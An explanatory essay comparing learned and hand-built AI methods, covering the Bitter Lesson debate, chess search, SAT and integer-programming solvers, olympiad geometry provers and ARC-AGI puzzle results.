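The supply of text and computing power now mainly determines how much the model learns, and both have grown far faster than any company's staff. A fairly small LLM has 8 billion weights. At 16 binary digits each, that makes 1.28 × 10¹¹ digits, which Turing's sixty programmers would need nearly 6,000 years to type. Many of those digits are redundant, so the comparison overstates how much the model has learned, but even a hundredth of them would be more than Turing asked for.

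People still do much of the work. Some wrote the training text, for their own reasons and mostly without pay from the AI companies, and others rate answers and write examples for the later stages of training. But a model can now use this work without anyone translating it into logic.

Training has drawbacks that Cyc avoided. Cyc can list every fact and rule behind an answer, and its staff can correct a wrong fact by editing a line. Nobody can read a network's weights in this way. Turing predicted this, writing that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it.

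Training alone would not have solved DEC's problem either. When the company launched a new disk drive, a network would have had no past orders containing it to learn from, while an engineer could write a rule for it the same day. A company today might give an LLM the drive's manual along with each order. That could work well, but the knowledge about the drive would still come from a document that somebody had to write and keep current.

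### What "The Bitter Lesson" says

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from this history that general methods that can use more computing power work best in the end, by a large margin, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a slightly longer period, much more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the others.

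He describes a pattern with four stages. Researchers build their knowledge into a program. This always helps at first, and they find it satisfying. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge may even hinder further progress. Finally, a breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Sutton names both search and learning, but people often forget search. In the *Nature* feature's summary of the essay, for example, chess programs based on human strategies lost out to programs that were "fed lots of game data". But Sutton's main chess example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and he credits its massive search and says that learning did not play a big role. He objects to building in human knowledge of a subject. His argument therefore supports programs that don't learn, as long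 as they can make good use of more computing power. It counts against Cyc, because faster computers would have sped up Cyc's inferences without adding any axioms.

LLMs scale extremely well, but they fit Sutton's argument awkwardly. He wants agents that can discover things as people do, "not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on human writing contains much of what people have discovered.

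Sutton's evidence is good but less tidy than his essay suggests. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones. Chess is a less clear case, because Deep Blue won by combining search with human knowledge. It evaluated positions using thousands of features, many of them designed by hand. Sutton allows that the two "need not run counter to each other", and says only that in practice they tend to, because time spent on one is taken from the other.

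#### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that machine learning still relies on human ingenuity but has moved it to places where people forget to count it. His first example is the assumption built into AlexNet and similar networks that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. He says that making a network learn this as well would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the network's design and training procedure, and they put their knowledge into the labels on the training pictures. Brooks also complains that networks need millions of examples where people can learn from a handful, that chips are improving more slowly than they used to, and that a self-driving car's computers draw about 2,500 watts while a brain runs on 20.

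The point about built-in design is the strongest, and Sutton partly concedes it in advance, since he mentions that modern vision networks keep convolution (using the same detectors across the whole image, as AlexNet did) and certain invariances. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained an image network with most of that built-in knowledge removed. It did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about a million pictures, but better when trained on 300 million. The built-in knowledge made up for a lot of data, as Brooks said, but it stopped being an advantage once there was enough data, as Sutton said.

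Some of Brooks's other points have held up better than others. Labels matter less than they did, because LLMs train mostly on unlabelled text. Cost has not stopped progress so far, because companies have paid it. But his remark about how few examples people need is still true, and it matters most where data is scarce, as with DEC's new disk drives.

The kind of knowledge people build in also matters. A commenter under Brooks's post suggested adding knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. "An object can appear anywhere in the frame" does this almost perfectly and is easy to state. "People love their children" wrongly rules out parents who don't, and a program that relies on such statements needs millions more of them.

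Sutton told *Nature* in the same 2025 feature that the bitter lesson "still applies to today's AI", which is why he called a symbolic, more manually crafted addition "probably a mistake", as quoted earlier. His argument applies to manually crafted parts that have to grow as the program covers more of the world, as XCON's and Cyc's did, but it has much less force against parts that people can write once and then leave alone, such as the rules of chess or a program that checks each step of a proof.

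## How search and deduction work without training

Sutton's argument supports any method that improves as computers get faster, whether or not it learns. Search can improve this way, and so can deduction, which works out what must follow from the statements a program starts with. Both kinds of program can benefit from a faster machine without anyone writing down more knowledge for them.

### Looking ahead in chess

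In a typical chess position, the player to move has about 35 legal moves, and the opponent has about 35 replies to each. Programmers call one move by one side a ply. Looking ahead two plies means considering about 1,200 positions, four plies 1.5 million and six plies 1.8 billion. For d plies, the number of positions is roughly

N ≈ 35ᵈ

Computer scientists call this kind of growth combinatorial explosion. No computer can follow every line of play to the end of a normal game, so a program stops at some depth and uses an evaluation to score the positions it has reached.

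It then works backwards, giving a position with White to move the highest score among the positions that could come next, and a position with Black to move the lowest. This procedure, called minimax, assumes that each side will choose its best move. Even a crude evaluation can produce good play this way. Counting pieces won't reveal that a queen is about to get trapped, but a search that looks far enough ahead will reach positions where the queen is gone.

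A program can also skip most of the tree without changing its answer. Suppose it has examined one move for White and found that it leads to an even game. It then tries a second move, and the first reply it examines wins White's queen. The second move is already worse than the first, so the program can ignore the 34 other replies. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, saves the most when the program examines the strongest moves first. If it always did so, the number of final positions would fall to about 2 × 35^(d/2) for an even number of plies, and the program could look nearly twice as far ahead in the same time.

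Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in 1997, ran this kind of search on special hardware. Its designers' slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, describe 30 linked computers with 16 chess chips each, examining an average of 200 million positions a second. In three minutes, that comes to 3.6 × 10¹⁰ positions, slightly too few to search seven plies without pruning but enough to search at most twelve with perfect pruning.

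Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built Deep Blue, reported in 2002 that a three-minute search reached about twelve plies on average. The close agreement is partly luck, because no program orders its moves perfectly, the average speed during the match was closer to 126 million positions a second, and Deep Blue spent some of its time following forcing sequences much further.

Deep Blue's other strength was its hand-written chess knowledge. According to the slides, the designers wanted to put every evaluation term from the chess books on the chip, along with terms for every known weakness of chess computers, and considered this more important than the chip's speed. The machine wasn't completely free of learning by the strict test given earlier, because it used statistics from 700,000 grandmaster games to favour some opening moves, though these mattered only early in the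 game.

In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs measured the effect of computing power alone by playing versions of his chess machine Belle against each other that differed only in how far they looked ahead. Each extra ply (a move by one side) added roughly 200 rating points, though the gain shrank as the searches got deeper. With good pruning, an extra ply takes about six times as much computation, the square root of the roughly 35 legal moves in a typical position. A sixfold increase is a little over two and a half doublings, so each doubling of speed added around 80 points without any new chess knowledge.

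### A SAT solver, step by step

A chess program searches for a good move and is still useful if it occasionally picks a bad one, but a SAT solver must determine with certainty whether a formula can be made true by some choice of true and false values for its variables.

Many practical problems reduce to this question. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, mention checking software, comparing circuits and working out which software packages can be installed together. The last of these makes a good small example. Let a, b, c and d each be true if the user installs that package. Package a needs both b and c. Anyone who has b and c together also needs d, but d can't run alongside a. Written as clauses, each of which must be true, this is

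- (not-a or b)
- (not-a or c)
- (not-b or not-c or d)
- (not-d or not-a)

Can the user install a? A solver could go about it like this:

1. It guesses that a is true.
2. The first clause can now hold only if b is true, and the second only if c is true, so the solver sets both to true.
3. With b and c true, the third clause forces d to be true.
4. The last clause requires either d or a to be false, and both are true. This is a conflict.
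5. The solver traces the conflict to its cause and records a new clause, not-a.
6. It backtracks, which means withdrawing the guess and everything that followed from it. The recorded clause now makes a false. Three of the four original clauses then hold whatever the other values are, and the solver can satisfy the remaining one by making b false.

The formula can be true, then, but only if the user leaves out a.

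Step 5 uses a rule called resolution. If one clause contains d and another contains not-d, the rest of at least one of them must be true, because d can't be both true and false. Applying the rule to the last two clauses removes d and gives (not-a or not-b or not-c). Combining that with the second clause removes c and leaves (not-a or not-b), and combining that with the first clause removes b and leaves not-a.

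The four variables have 16 possible combinations of values, and the recorded clause rules out eight of them. In a bigger formula, a recorded clause can rule out far more. Suppose a solver makes 40 guesses before it reaches a conflict, and only the third, twelfth and fortieth contributed to it. The recorded clause forbids those three guesses together, whatever values the other variables have. The solver can jump back to the twelfth guess, dropping the 27 irrelevant ones in between, and the clause then forces it to reverse the fortieth. Without the clause, it might repeat the same mistake for every combination of values of those 27 variables.

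Solvers of the early 1990s guessed, worked out what each guess forced, and backtracked, but most did not record clauses. The computer scientist Donald Knuth later wrote both kinds of solver in the same style, which makes them unusually easy to compare fairly. On a set of 200 formulas, with 15 minutes for each on a 2019 computer, his older-style solver solved 4 and his clause-recording one solved 98. Simplifying the formulas beforehand raised the totals to 45 and 104.

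### Why "clause learning" is deduction

Step 5 is called "clause learning", but it is not machine learning. Every assignment that satisfies the original four clauses also satisfies not-a, so adding not-a can't remove a solution. One conflict is enough to prove not-a, and no later conflict can show it to be wrong, whereas the next message could always be evidence against the spam filter's weight for "prize".

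Parallel solvers depend on this difference. MallobSat, a solver from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, runs many nearly identical copies of a program on one formula, and the copies exchange the clauses they record. Each copy can use another's clause immediately because the clause holds for the formula no matter which copy deduced it. But a clause about one user's packages doesn't help with a different formula, so the solver normally discards its clauses when it finishes.

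The way a solver chooses its next guess is harder to classify. Most modern solvers keep a score for each variable, raise it when the variable takes part in a conflict, and guess high-scoring variables first. This uses past experience to predict which guesses will be useful. In 2016, Jia Hui Liang and colleagues went further and used a method from reinforcement learning to design the scores in the solver MapleSAT. By the strict test, such a solver arguably has a small learned part, but that part affects only speed. With a fixed order of guesses, the solver would still eventually get the right answer, though for many formulas it would take far too long.

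### Old solvers on new computers

These programs have improved a great deal, but the computers have too. To separate the two, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran new solvers on an old computer and old solvers on a new one. The old machine was a 1999 PC with a 467 MHz processor. Each solver had 15 minutes per formula, and these are the numbers solved out of 200:

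| | 1999 PC | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three solvers from 1996–2003 | 37 to 73 (87 between them) | 71 to 93 (124 between them) |
| Three solvers from 2016–2019 | 77 to 106 (124 between them) | 188 to 195 (198 between them) |

Better programs alone raised the combined total from 87 to 124, as did better hardware alone. Together they raised it to 198, three times the gain from either. Part of the reason may be that developers write solvers for the machines of their time. MapleSAT's 2019 version did best on the new computer but solved only 77 formulas on the old one, and Fichte and colleagues suspect that its data structures suit modern hardware. Two decades of hardware progress raised the count for Grasp, the oldest solver, only from 73 formulas to 76. The formulas had to fit in a 1999 PC's memory, so the study left out the very large ones that modern solvers handle.

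Integer programming, the usual method for problems such as deciding how many vans to send from each depot, provides similar evidence. The solver first ignores the requirement that the answers be whole numbers, which makes the problem much easier. Suppose the cheapest plan uses 3.5 vans. The solver splits the problem into two cases, at most 3 vans and at least 4, and repeats the process on each. If it has already found a whole-number plan costing $950, and one of the cases would cost at least $980 even with fractions allowed, it discards that case. As in chess, the program can skip a whole branch once it has established that nothing in it can beat the best option found so far.

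Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared old and new solvers on the same modern computer, using the fastest solver from each period for each problem. They measured the hardware speedup separately by running old software on an old machine and a new one. Over the two decades, computers became about 20 times faster and algorithms for integer programs about 50 times faster, for a combined speedup of about 1,000 times.

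The figure of 50 covers only problems that the old solvers could finish. A standard 2017 collection has 240 problems, including 149 that no old solver could finish in a full day, even on the modern machine, while the new solvers typically took under two minutes. Koch and colleagues show that by changing the time limit and the penalty for unsolved problems, they could have reported any speed-up from 37 to 8,125 times on that collection. They also warn that developers had tuned the new solvers on these public problems.

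Most of the improvement came from examining fewer cases. On one problem, an old solver on an old PC worked through 16,768 cases in 268 seconds. A new solver on a new machine needed one case and a tenth of a second, because it tightened the problem enough at the start that it didn't have to split it into more cases. Giving the old solvers a day instead of two hours would have helped much less, because they would have solved only 14 more problems.

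A chess program gets steadily stronger as it runs faster, but a solver that is stuck usually needs a better algorithm, and so far people have had to think of most of those. Relying on people limits solvers less than it limits Cyc, because a good way of tightening integer programs can help with problems involving vans, timetables and power stations, while a fact given to Cyc, such as that animals have heads, helps only with questions about animals.

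Estimates of the rate of progress vary widely. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that speed on 1,892 integer programs doubled every 13 months for 21 years, with hardware held fixed. That compounds to a gain of nearly 700,000-fold, compared with 50-fold over about the same length of time in the study by Koch and colleagues. The two studies cover different years and treat unsolved problems differently, and the earlier period seems to have been exceptionally good. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the total gain since the early 2000s, including hardware, at between a thousandfold and a millionfold. Progress continues, partly because solvers have begun to use graphics processors effectively, which no leading solver did in 2020.

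Integer programming may also be an unusually favourable example. In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that gains from algorithms had far exceeded gains from faster processors in many areas. Thompson (2021) points out in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* that the council based this claim on data about linear solvers, which are closely related to integer-programming solvers.

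Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, had already tried to correct for this kind of selection by looking at several fields and favoring competition results over success stories chosen in hindsight. SAT solvers improved by only 5–15% a year in the competitions from 2007 to 2011. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, about half of that from better hardware. Across the fields she studied, better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware did.

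Her survey also shows the risk of extrapolating from such figures. In 2013, a year after AlexNet, machine learning was the field where she found "steeply diminishing progress", at least when measured by percentage accuracy, though she noted that progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up. By 2017, AI Impacts, a research group that republished her findings, had added that they predated much faster progress in machine learning.

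### Symmetry breaking and the 2026 competition

SAT solvers are still improving, and the best recent example is a better version of an old idea. Suppose a solver has to put eleven pigeons into ten holes with no two sharing. Anyone can see that this is impossible, but a solver working only from the clauses may try pigeon 1 in hole 1, fail, try it in hole 2, fail in the same way, and so on. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that even the shortest resolution proof of this grows exponentially with the number of pigeons.

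But the holes are interchangeable, so if any solution exists, one exists with pigeon 1 in hole 1, and the solver can add that placement as a clause. This leaves ten pigeons and nine holes, which are also interchangeable, so the solver can repeat the step. After ten steps, one pigeon is left with no hole, which proves that there is no solution. Unlike a recorded clause, a symmetry-breaking clause can remove solutions, but it always leaves at least one if any exist.

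Markus Anders, Cayden Codel and Marijn Heule developed a version of this for formulas in general, described in *Simplify, Order, Break, Repeat*, in Ignatiev and Szeider (2026), *29th International Conference on Theory and Applications of Satisfiability Testing (SAT 2026)*. Earlier methods often added long clauses that made the formula much bigger. Their program, Satsuma, adds only clauses with one or two entries, simplifies the formula, and looks for symmetries again in what is left. They tested it by running it before an established solver, CaDiCaL. They used the SAT Competition's usual score, which adds up the running times and counts an unsolved formula as twice the time limit. Satsuma improved the score by 22% on the formulas from the 2025 competition and by 12% on another collection.

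Satsuma was then part of the winning entries of 2026. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), from the Karlsruhe group behind MallobSat, reports that Satsuma combined with the solver Kissat won the main track, solving 276 formulas with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. The group's own solver, with Satsuma added, won the 32-core parallel track by solving 300 formulas, while the runner-up solved 282. A year earlier, the group's solver had won that track by only 3% in the score, according to SAtRes' *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025).

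The order of the steps matters. In *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026*, Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues (2026) explain that they break symmetries before a second round of simplification because simplifying can obscure the symmetries. They also state that their code was not AI-tuned and contains no lines written by AIs acting autonomously. Under the rules in the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, AI-written and AI-tuned solvers have separate prizes and can't win the regular ones, so these rankings don't cover all of the 2026 results.

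The competition doesn't isolate what Satsuma contributed, since the winning entries differed from their rivals in other ways too. The test with CaDiCaL is better evidence for that. But the results do give a rough idea of what more hardware is worth. In the cloud track, the Karlsruhe solver had 800 cores and 200 seconds per formula, five times as much total computation as in the parallel track, and solved 301 formulas instead of 300. It did so in a fifth of the time, which is valuable to anyone waiting for an answer, but the extra computation brought hardly any new formulas within reach. (The comparison is loose, because the machines differed and the formulas may have too.)

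### Where search and deduction stop

SAT was the first problem proved to be NP-complete, which means that a fast method for solving every SAT formula would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. If the work doubles with each added variable, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more variables in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand.

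Real formulas are usually much easier to solve than this. Modern solvers can handle some with millions of variables, as Green and colleagues note, but can fail on far smaller random ones. Fichte and colleagues write that there is no good theoretical understanding of how solvers behave in practice. It is therefore hard to predict whether a solver will finish a new problem quickly or take impractically long.

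Some of the hard cases are hard only for a particular kind of reasoning. Suppose x and y must differ, y and z must differ, and x and z must differ, where each is 0 or 1. Written as sums in which only odd or even matters, these are

x + y = 1
y + z = 1
x + z = 1

Adding them gives an even number on the left, since each variable appears twice, and 3 on the right, so no solution exists. The same method works for thousands of variables, but a solver limited to resolution may need exponentially many steps. Paul Beame and Glenn Sun explain in Ignatiev and Szeider's volume that clause-recording solvers produce resolution proofs, so any problem that is provably hard for resolution is also hard for them. Their solver, Xorcle, can record clauses made of such equations, and it beat established solvers on a selection of problems of this type.

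Search is also harder when nobody can write a good evaluation. The board game Go has around 250 legal moves in a typical position, so the positions that Deep Blue could examine in three minutes would cover fewer than five plies without pruning. Worse, experts could not turn their judgement of a Go position into a formula that a program could use. Grace found that Go programs still improved by about one stone, a unit of handicap, per year over three decades. But none beat a top professional without a handicap until DeepMind combined search with trained networks in AlphaGo.

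Both methods also need someone to state the problem exactly. In the package example, if the developer of d had forgotten to list its conflict with a, the solver would have accepted all four packages and the user's software would have crashed. The solver's reasoning would still have been valid, so a faster computer would not have prevented the error.

Finally, neither search nor deduction can supply facts about the world that aren't in the problem or the program, though a solver can still find answers that people didn't know. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to settle the open question of whether you can colour every whole number red or blue so that whenever a² + b² = c², a, b and c are not all the same colour. They showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. The solver couldn't try every colouring, since there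 are more than 10²³⁵⁵ of them. It took about two days on 800 processor cores, and the proof filled 200 terabytes.

The rules of arithmetic already implied that answer, though nobody had been able to work it out. No such rules imply the travel times a route planner needs, so a person or another system has to measure them.

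## Geometry and puzzle tests of programs that do not learn

The axioms of school geometry imply its theorems, so a program can search for proofs without learning anything first. Geometry is also one of the few subjects in which researchers have tested trained and untrained programs on the same hard problems. Most of these problems come from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for top school students.

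### Rules, algebra and an extra point

Most of these programs are built around a deduction engine with two parts. One part applies rules such as "if two sides of a triangle are equal, the angles opposite them are equal". The other part does algebra. It gives every line a direction, measured in degrees from the horizontal, and turns each fact about angles into an equation between directions.

Suppose M is the midpoint of AB, and C is as far from M as A and B are. The engine has to prove that AC and BC meet at a right angle. Triangle AMC has two equal sides, and so does triangle BMC, so the rule about equal angles applies to both. If d(AC) is the direction of the line AC, this gives

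d(AC) − d(AB) = d(MC) − d(AC)
d(BC) − d(AB) = d(MC) − d(BC)

Rearranging these equations gives 2d(AC) = d(AB) + d(MC) = 2d(BC). A line turned by 180° is the same line, so the equations hold only up to multiples of 180°, and the directions of AC and BC can differ by 0° or 90°. A difference of 0° would put A, B and C on one line. The engine can check from the diagram's coordinates that they aren't, so the angle between AC and BC is 90°.

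A real engine handles many such equations at once by eliminating one unknown after another. It treats ratios of lengths the same way after taking logarithms, which turn a/b = c/d into log a − log b = log c − log d. The two parts of the engine pass new facts to each other until neither can add more. The engine in *Euclid-Omni* (Li, Bi and colleagues, 2026) solved 16 of a standard set of 30 IMO problems, but solved none when either part was switched off.

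Many proofs also need a point that the problem doesn't mention. Take the converse of the theorem above, where the angle at C is a right angle and the task is to prove that M is as far from C as from A. An engine may have this built in as a rule, but suppose it doesn't. The trick is to add N, the midpoint of AC. The line MN joins the midpoints of two sides of the triangle, so it is parallel to BC and therefore perpendicular to AC. Since MN also passes through the midpoint of AC, every point on it, including M, is equally far from A and C.

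An engine could run forever without finding this proof, because its rules only relate points already in the diagram. Something else has to add N, chosen from many possible points. Ten points have 45 midpoints and up to 45 lines between them, and those lines form 990 pairs that might cross somewhere useful. With about a thousand candidates for each new point, adding two points means about a million combinations.

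### AlphaGeometry's trained model

In AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, a small language model proposes the extra points for a proof. The developers trained it without human-written problems. They generated random diagrams and had the engine deduce everything it could about each one. For each deduced fact, a program traced the proof backwards and identified the points needed to state the fact. Any other points in the proof were extra, and the model learned to supply them from the statement alone. Only about 9% of its 100 million training examples contained extra points.

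AlphaGeometry first tries the engine on a new problem. If the engine gets stuck, the model suggests points to add, and the engine tries again with each suggestion. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, call the model a key to this success, since it raised the number of problems solved from 14 to 25 out of 30. The developers had also tried hand-written rules for adding points, such as adding a particular midpoint whenever two others were present. With those rules, the system solved only 18 problems, so the trained model seemed to be doing something that hand-written rules couldn't.

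### HAGeo, with no trained model

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding points at random in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. Their own engine solved 15 of the 30 problems unaided and 25 with random extra points. They also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs was wrong, because a step assumed without proof that three points lie on one line, so they count 24 for AlphaGeometry.

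The full program, HAGeo, chooses points more carefully. It calculates coordinates for everything in the diagram and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point or a midpoint that lies on a circle. An exact coincidence usually has a reason, so such a point is more likely to help in a proof. HAGeo adds one such point, picked at random, in each of six rounds, then runs the engine on the enlarged diagram. If that fails, it starts again with a new set of points.

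HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at each. Chervonyi and colleagues put the average IMO gold medallist at 25.9 on the same set. HAGeo also solved the geometry problems from the 2024 and 2025 contests in under 20 seconds each, which is some evidence that its heuristics weren't just fitted to the older problems. People wrote every part of HAGeo, and it runs on ordinary processors.

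Thirty problems are too few to tell programs apart reliably, so Duan and colleagues assembled 409 more. Users of a Chinese olympiad platform had rated the new problems' difficulty on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 3.47, compared with 2.85 for the original 30. All the programs ran on a machine with 64 processor cores, and AlphaGeometry also had a graphics processor for its model. The model had an hour and a half to suggest points, and AlphaGeometry's engine then had another hour and a half to try them. Each engine run, for any program, could last at most a minute. HAGeo and the random version had 2,048 attempts per problem, roughly the number of engine runs AlphaGeometry made. HAGeo also had a longer trial with 8,192 attempts per problem.

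| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points (2,048) | HAGeo (2,048) | HAGeo (8,192) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 149 |
| 3–4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 93 |
| 4–5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 36 |
| 5–6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 6–7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 | 287 |

The fair comparison is 263 to 177, since with 8,192 attempts HAGeo had far more engine runs than AlphaGeometry. Even this comparison is less controlled than the Stockfish test, where the developers changed only the evaluation, because HAGeo has a different engine as well as a different way of choosing points. On the 30 IMO problems, its engine took 1.75 seconds on average and AlphaGeometry's took 43, so the one-minute limit probably lowered AlphaGeometry's score more. HAGeo's engine can also reason about two differently named points that turn out to be the same, which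 AlphaGeometry's can't. AlphaGeometry might also have done better with a wider search than the machine allowed.

The random version's lead over AlphaGeometry shows that a good engine with random suggestions can match a result that people had credited largely to a trained model. It doesn't prove that random points are better than the model's suggestions. Testing that would require connecting AlphaGeometry's model to the random version's faster engine. Without a random version to compare against, nobody can tell how much of a hybrid's success comes from its learned part and how much from trying many things.

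The comparison between HAGeo and the random version is cleaner because both use the same engine. Hand-written knowledge about which points tend to be useful added 59 solved problems, while using more computation, by making four times as many attempts, added 24. Even in the longer trial, HAGeo solved only nine of the 65 problems rated 5 or higher.

#### Wu's method

An older approach avoids extra points altogether. The mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published it in 1978, and it turns the whole problem into algebra. To prove the first theorem above, put A at (−1, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (x, y). C is at distance 1 from the midpoint, so

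x² + y² − 1 = 0

The lines AC and BC are perpendicular if

(x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0

Multiplying out the second equation gives the first, which proves the theorem. An olympiad problem gives many equations, and Wu's method eliminates their variables in a fixed order to determine whether the conclusion follows. The resulting proofs are often hard to interpret, as Li and colleagues note, because they consist of algebra with little visible geometry.

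Wu's method alone solves 15 of the 30 problems. In 2024, Shiven Sinha and colleagues combined it with AlphaGeometry's engine, without the language model, and solved 21. That is between the averages for bronze medallists (19.3) and silver medallists (22.9), so untrained programs were already strong before HAGeo.

#### AlphaGeometry2

The trained approach has also improved. AlphaGeometry2 uses several language models based on Google's Gemini and trained on about 300 million generated theorems. It runs parallel searches that share the facts they prove, and its engine is over 300 times faster than the original. It solved all 30 problems, and 42 of the 50 in a larger set that covers every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024.

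The engine alone solves 16 of those 50, so the models and the search around them account for the other 26. This is better evidence for learning than the original 14-to-25 comparison, because 42 is a much higher score and no untrained program is known to have reached it. But Chervonyi and colleagues' comparison table again has no version with random points, and HAGeo's 28 on the smaller set suggests that such a version would do well. The models also depend heavily on search. When they gave only their most likely suggestion, the system solved two of the 26 problems that need extra points, and with 32 suggestions but no tree search it solved nine.

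*Euclid-Omni* has the same gap. Li and colleagues trained a model on only 100,000 problems, and it raised their engine's score from 16 to 22, but adding random points had raised the score of Duan and colleagues' engine from 15 to 25. The two engines differ, so this doesn't show that the model was worse than random points, but it does make it hard to say how much the training helped.

### Finding a rule from a few examples

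A geometry program starts with all the rules it needs. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019, in which a program has to find the rule itself.

Each puzzle has a different rule, illustrated by two to six pairs of coloured grids, "before" and "after". Suppose every "before" grid contains several shapes, and in every "after" grid only the largest remains and has fallen to the bottom. The solver gets a new "before" grid and has to produce the "after" grid with every cell correct. If the largest shape is blue in all the examples, "keep the blue shape" fits them too, but it may give the wrong answer for the new grid.

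The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025. Its puzzles usually combine two or more rules, and its designers removed every puzzle that brute-force search could solve. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public solved each puzzle without training. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that this doesn't mean one person could solve them all.

By the strict test given earlier, no program can solve these puzzles without learning. It has to choose a rule because the rule fits some examples, and then rely on it for a new case. But a program can do this without a neural network or much training data, which makes ARC-AGI a useful test of symbolic methods.

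### AlexNot

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a symbolic program jokingly named after AlexNet and built to test how far a program could get without deep learning. For each puzzle, it searches for a short program that turns the "before" grids into the "after" grids.

The preference for short programs comes from data compression. Writing out three grids of 100 cells in ten colours, cell by cell, takes about 1,000 binary digits (300 × log₂10). In a programming language with 64 instructions, each instruction takes six digits to specify, so a three-instruction program that reproduces all three grids takes only 18. A two-instruction program that gets five cells wrong takes 12 digits plus about 58 to list the corrections, or about 70 in all. Adding a third instruction that fixes the errors therefore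 saves about 52 digits, while adding one that fixes nothing lengthens the description by six. This example is simplified, but AlexNot balances errors against complexity in much the same way.

AlexNot finds its programs by evolutionary search, guided by hand-written pattern-matchers that check the grids for basic features. People can read the resulting program to see which rule AlexNot found.

The program solved 16 of the 120 public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, a score of 13.33%. Each task took 30 seconds on one processor and cost $0.000035.

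#### Public and hidden tasks

Anyone can study the public tasks, and a developer who does may write parts of a program that suit them, even unintentionally. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, therefore keeps other tasks hidden. It uses a semi-private set to test companies' models and a private set for its yearly contest, in which programs run offline. Case and Danger describe AlexNot's score as on par with the top three private scores of 2025, but AlexNot's score came from the public tasks. The contest's winner that year, a trained system called NVARC, scored 24.03%, and the runner-up scored 16.53%, according to ARC Prize (2025).

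ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) marks each public puzzle as solved or unsolved, which allows a comparison on the same tasks. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 solved 114 of the 120 public puzzles (95%) and scored 90.4% on the semi-private set. The difference between the sets can matter, but it is much smaller than the gap between Opus 5 and AlexNot. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, the highest scores are now above 95%.

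| System | Task set | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot (2026) | public | 13.3% | $0.000035 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | public | 95% | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | semi-private | 93.8% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | semi-private | 94.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | semi-private | 95.8% | not given |
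| NVARC (2025 contest) | private | 24.0% | $0.20 |

In the 2026 contest, four teams scored above 85% on the private set. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry, Yi-Chia Chen's, got 91.25%. All the winning programs can run offline, so high scores no longer depend on a company's servers.

AlexNot costs about 5,700 times less per task than NVARC and about 63,000 times less than Opus 4.5. The gap with the newest models may be smaller, because prices have fallen quickly. In July 2026, the commentator Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the model's cost per task was "negligible" at a score above 90%. AlexNot is probably still much cheaper, but it leaves 104 of the 120 public puzzles unsolved.

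AlexNot's low cost doesn't show whether it would improve with thousands of times more computation, which matters more for a symbolic approach. Case and Danger report that it can process all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes on the contest's hardware. They used the remaining time to run NVARC alongside it, and the pair scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. This suggests that AlexNot solves some puzzles that NVARC misses. But subtracting NVARC's 24.03% wouldn't reliably give AlexNot's share, because that score came from a different year's contest and possibly different tasks.

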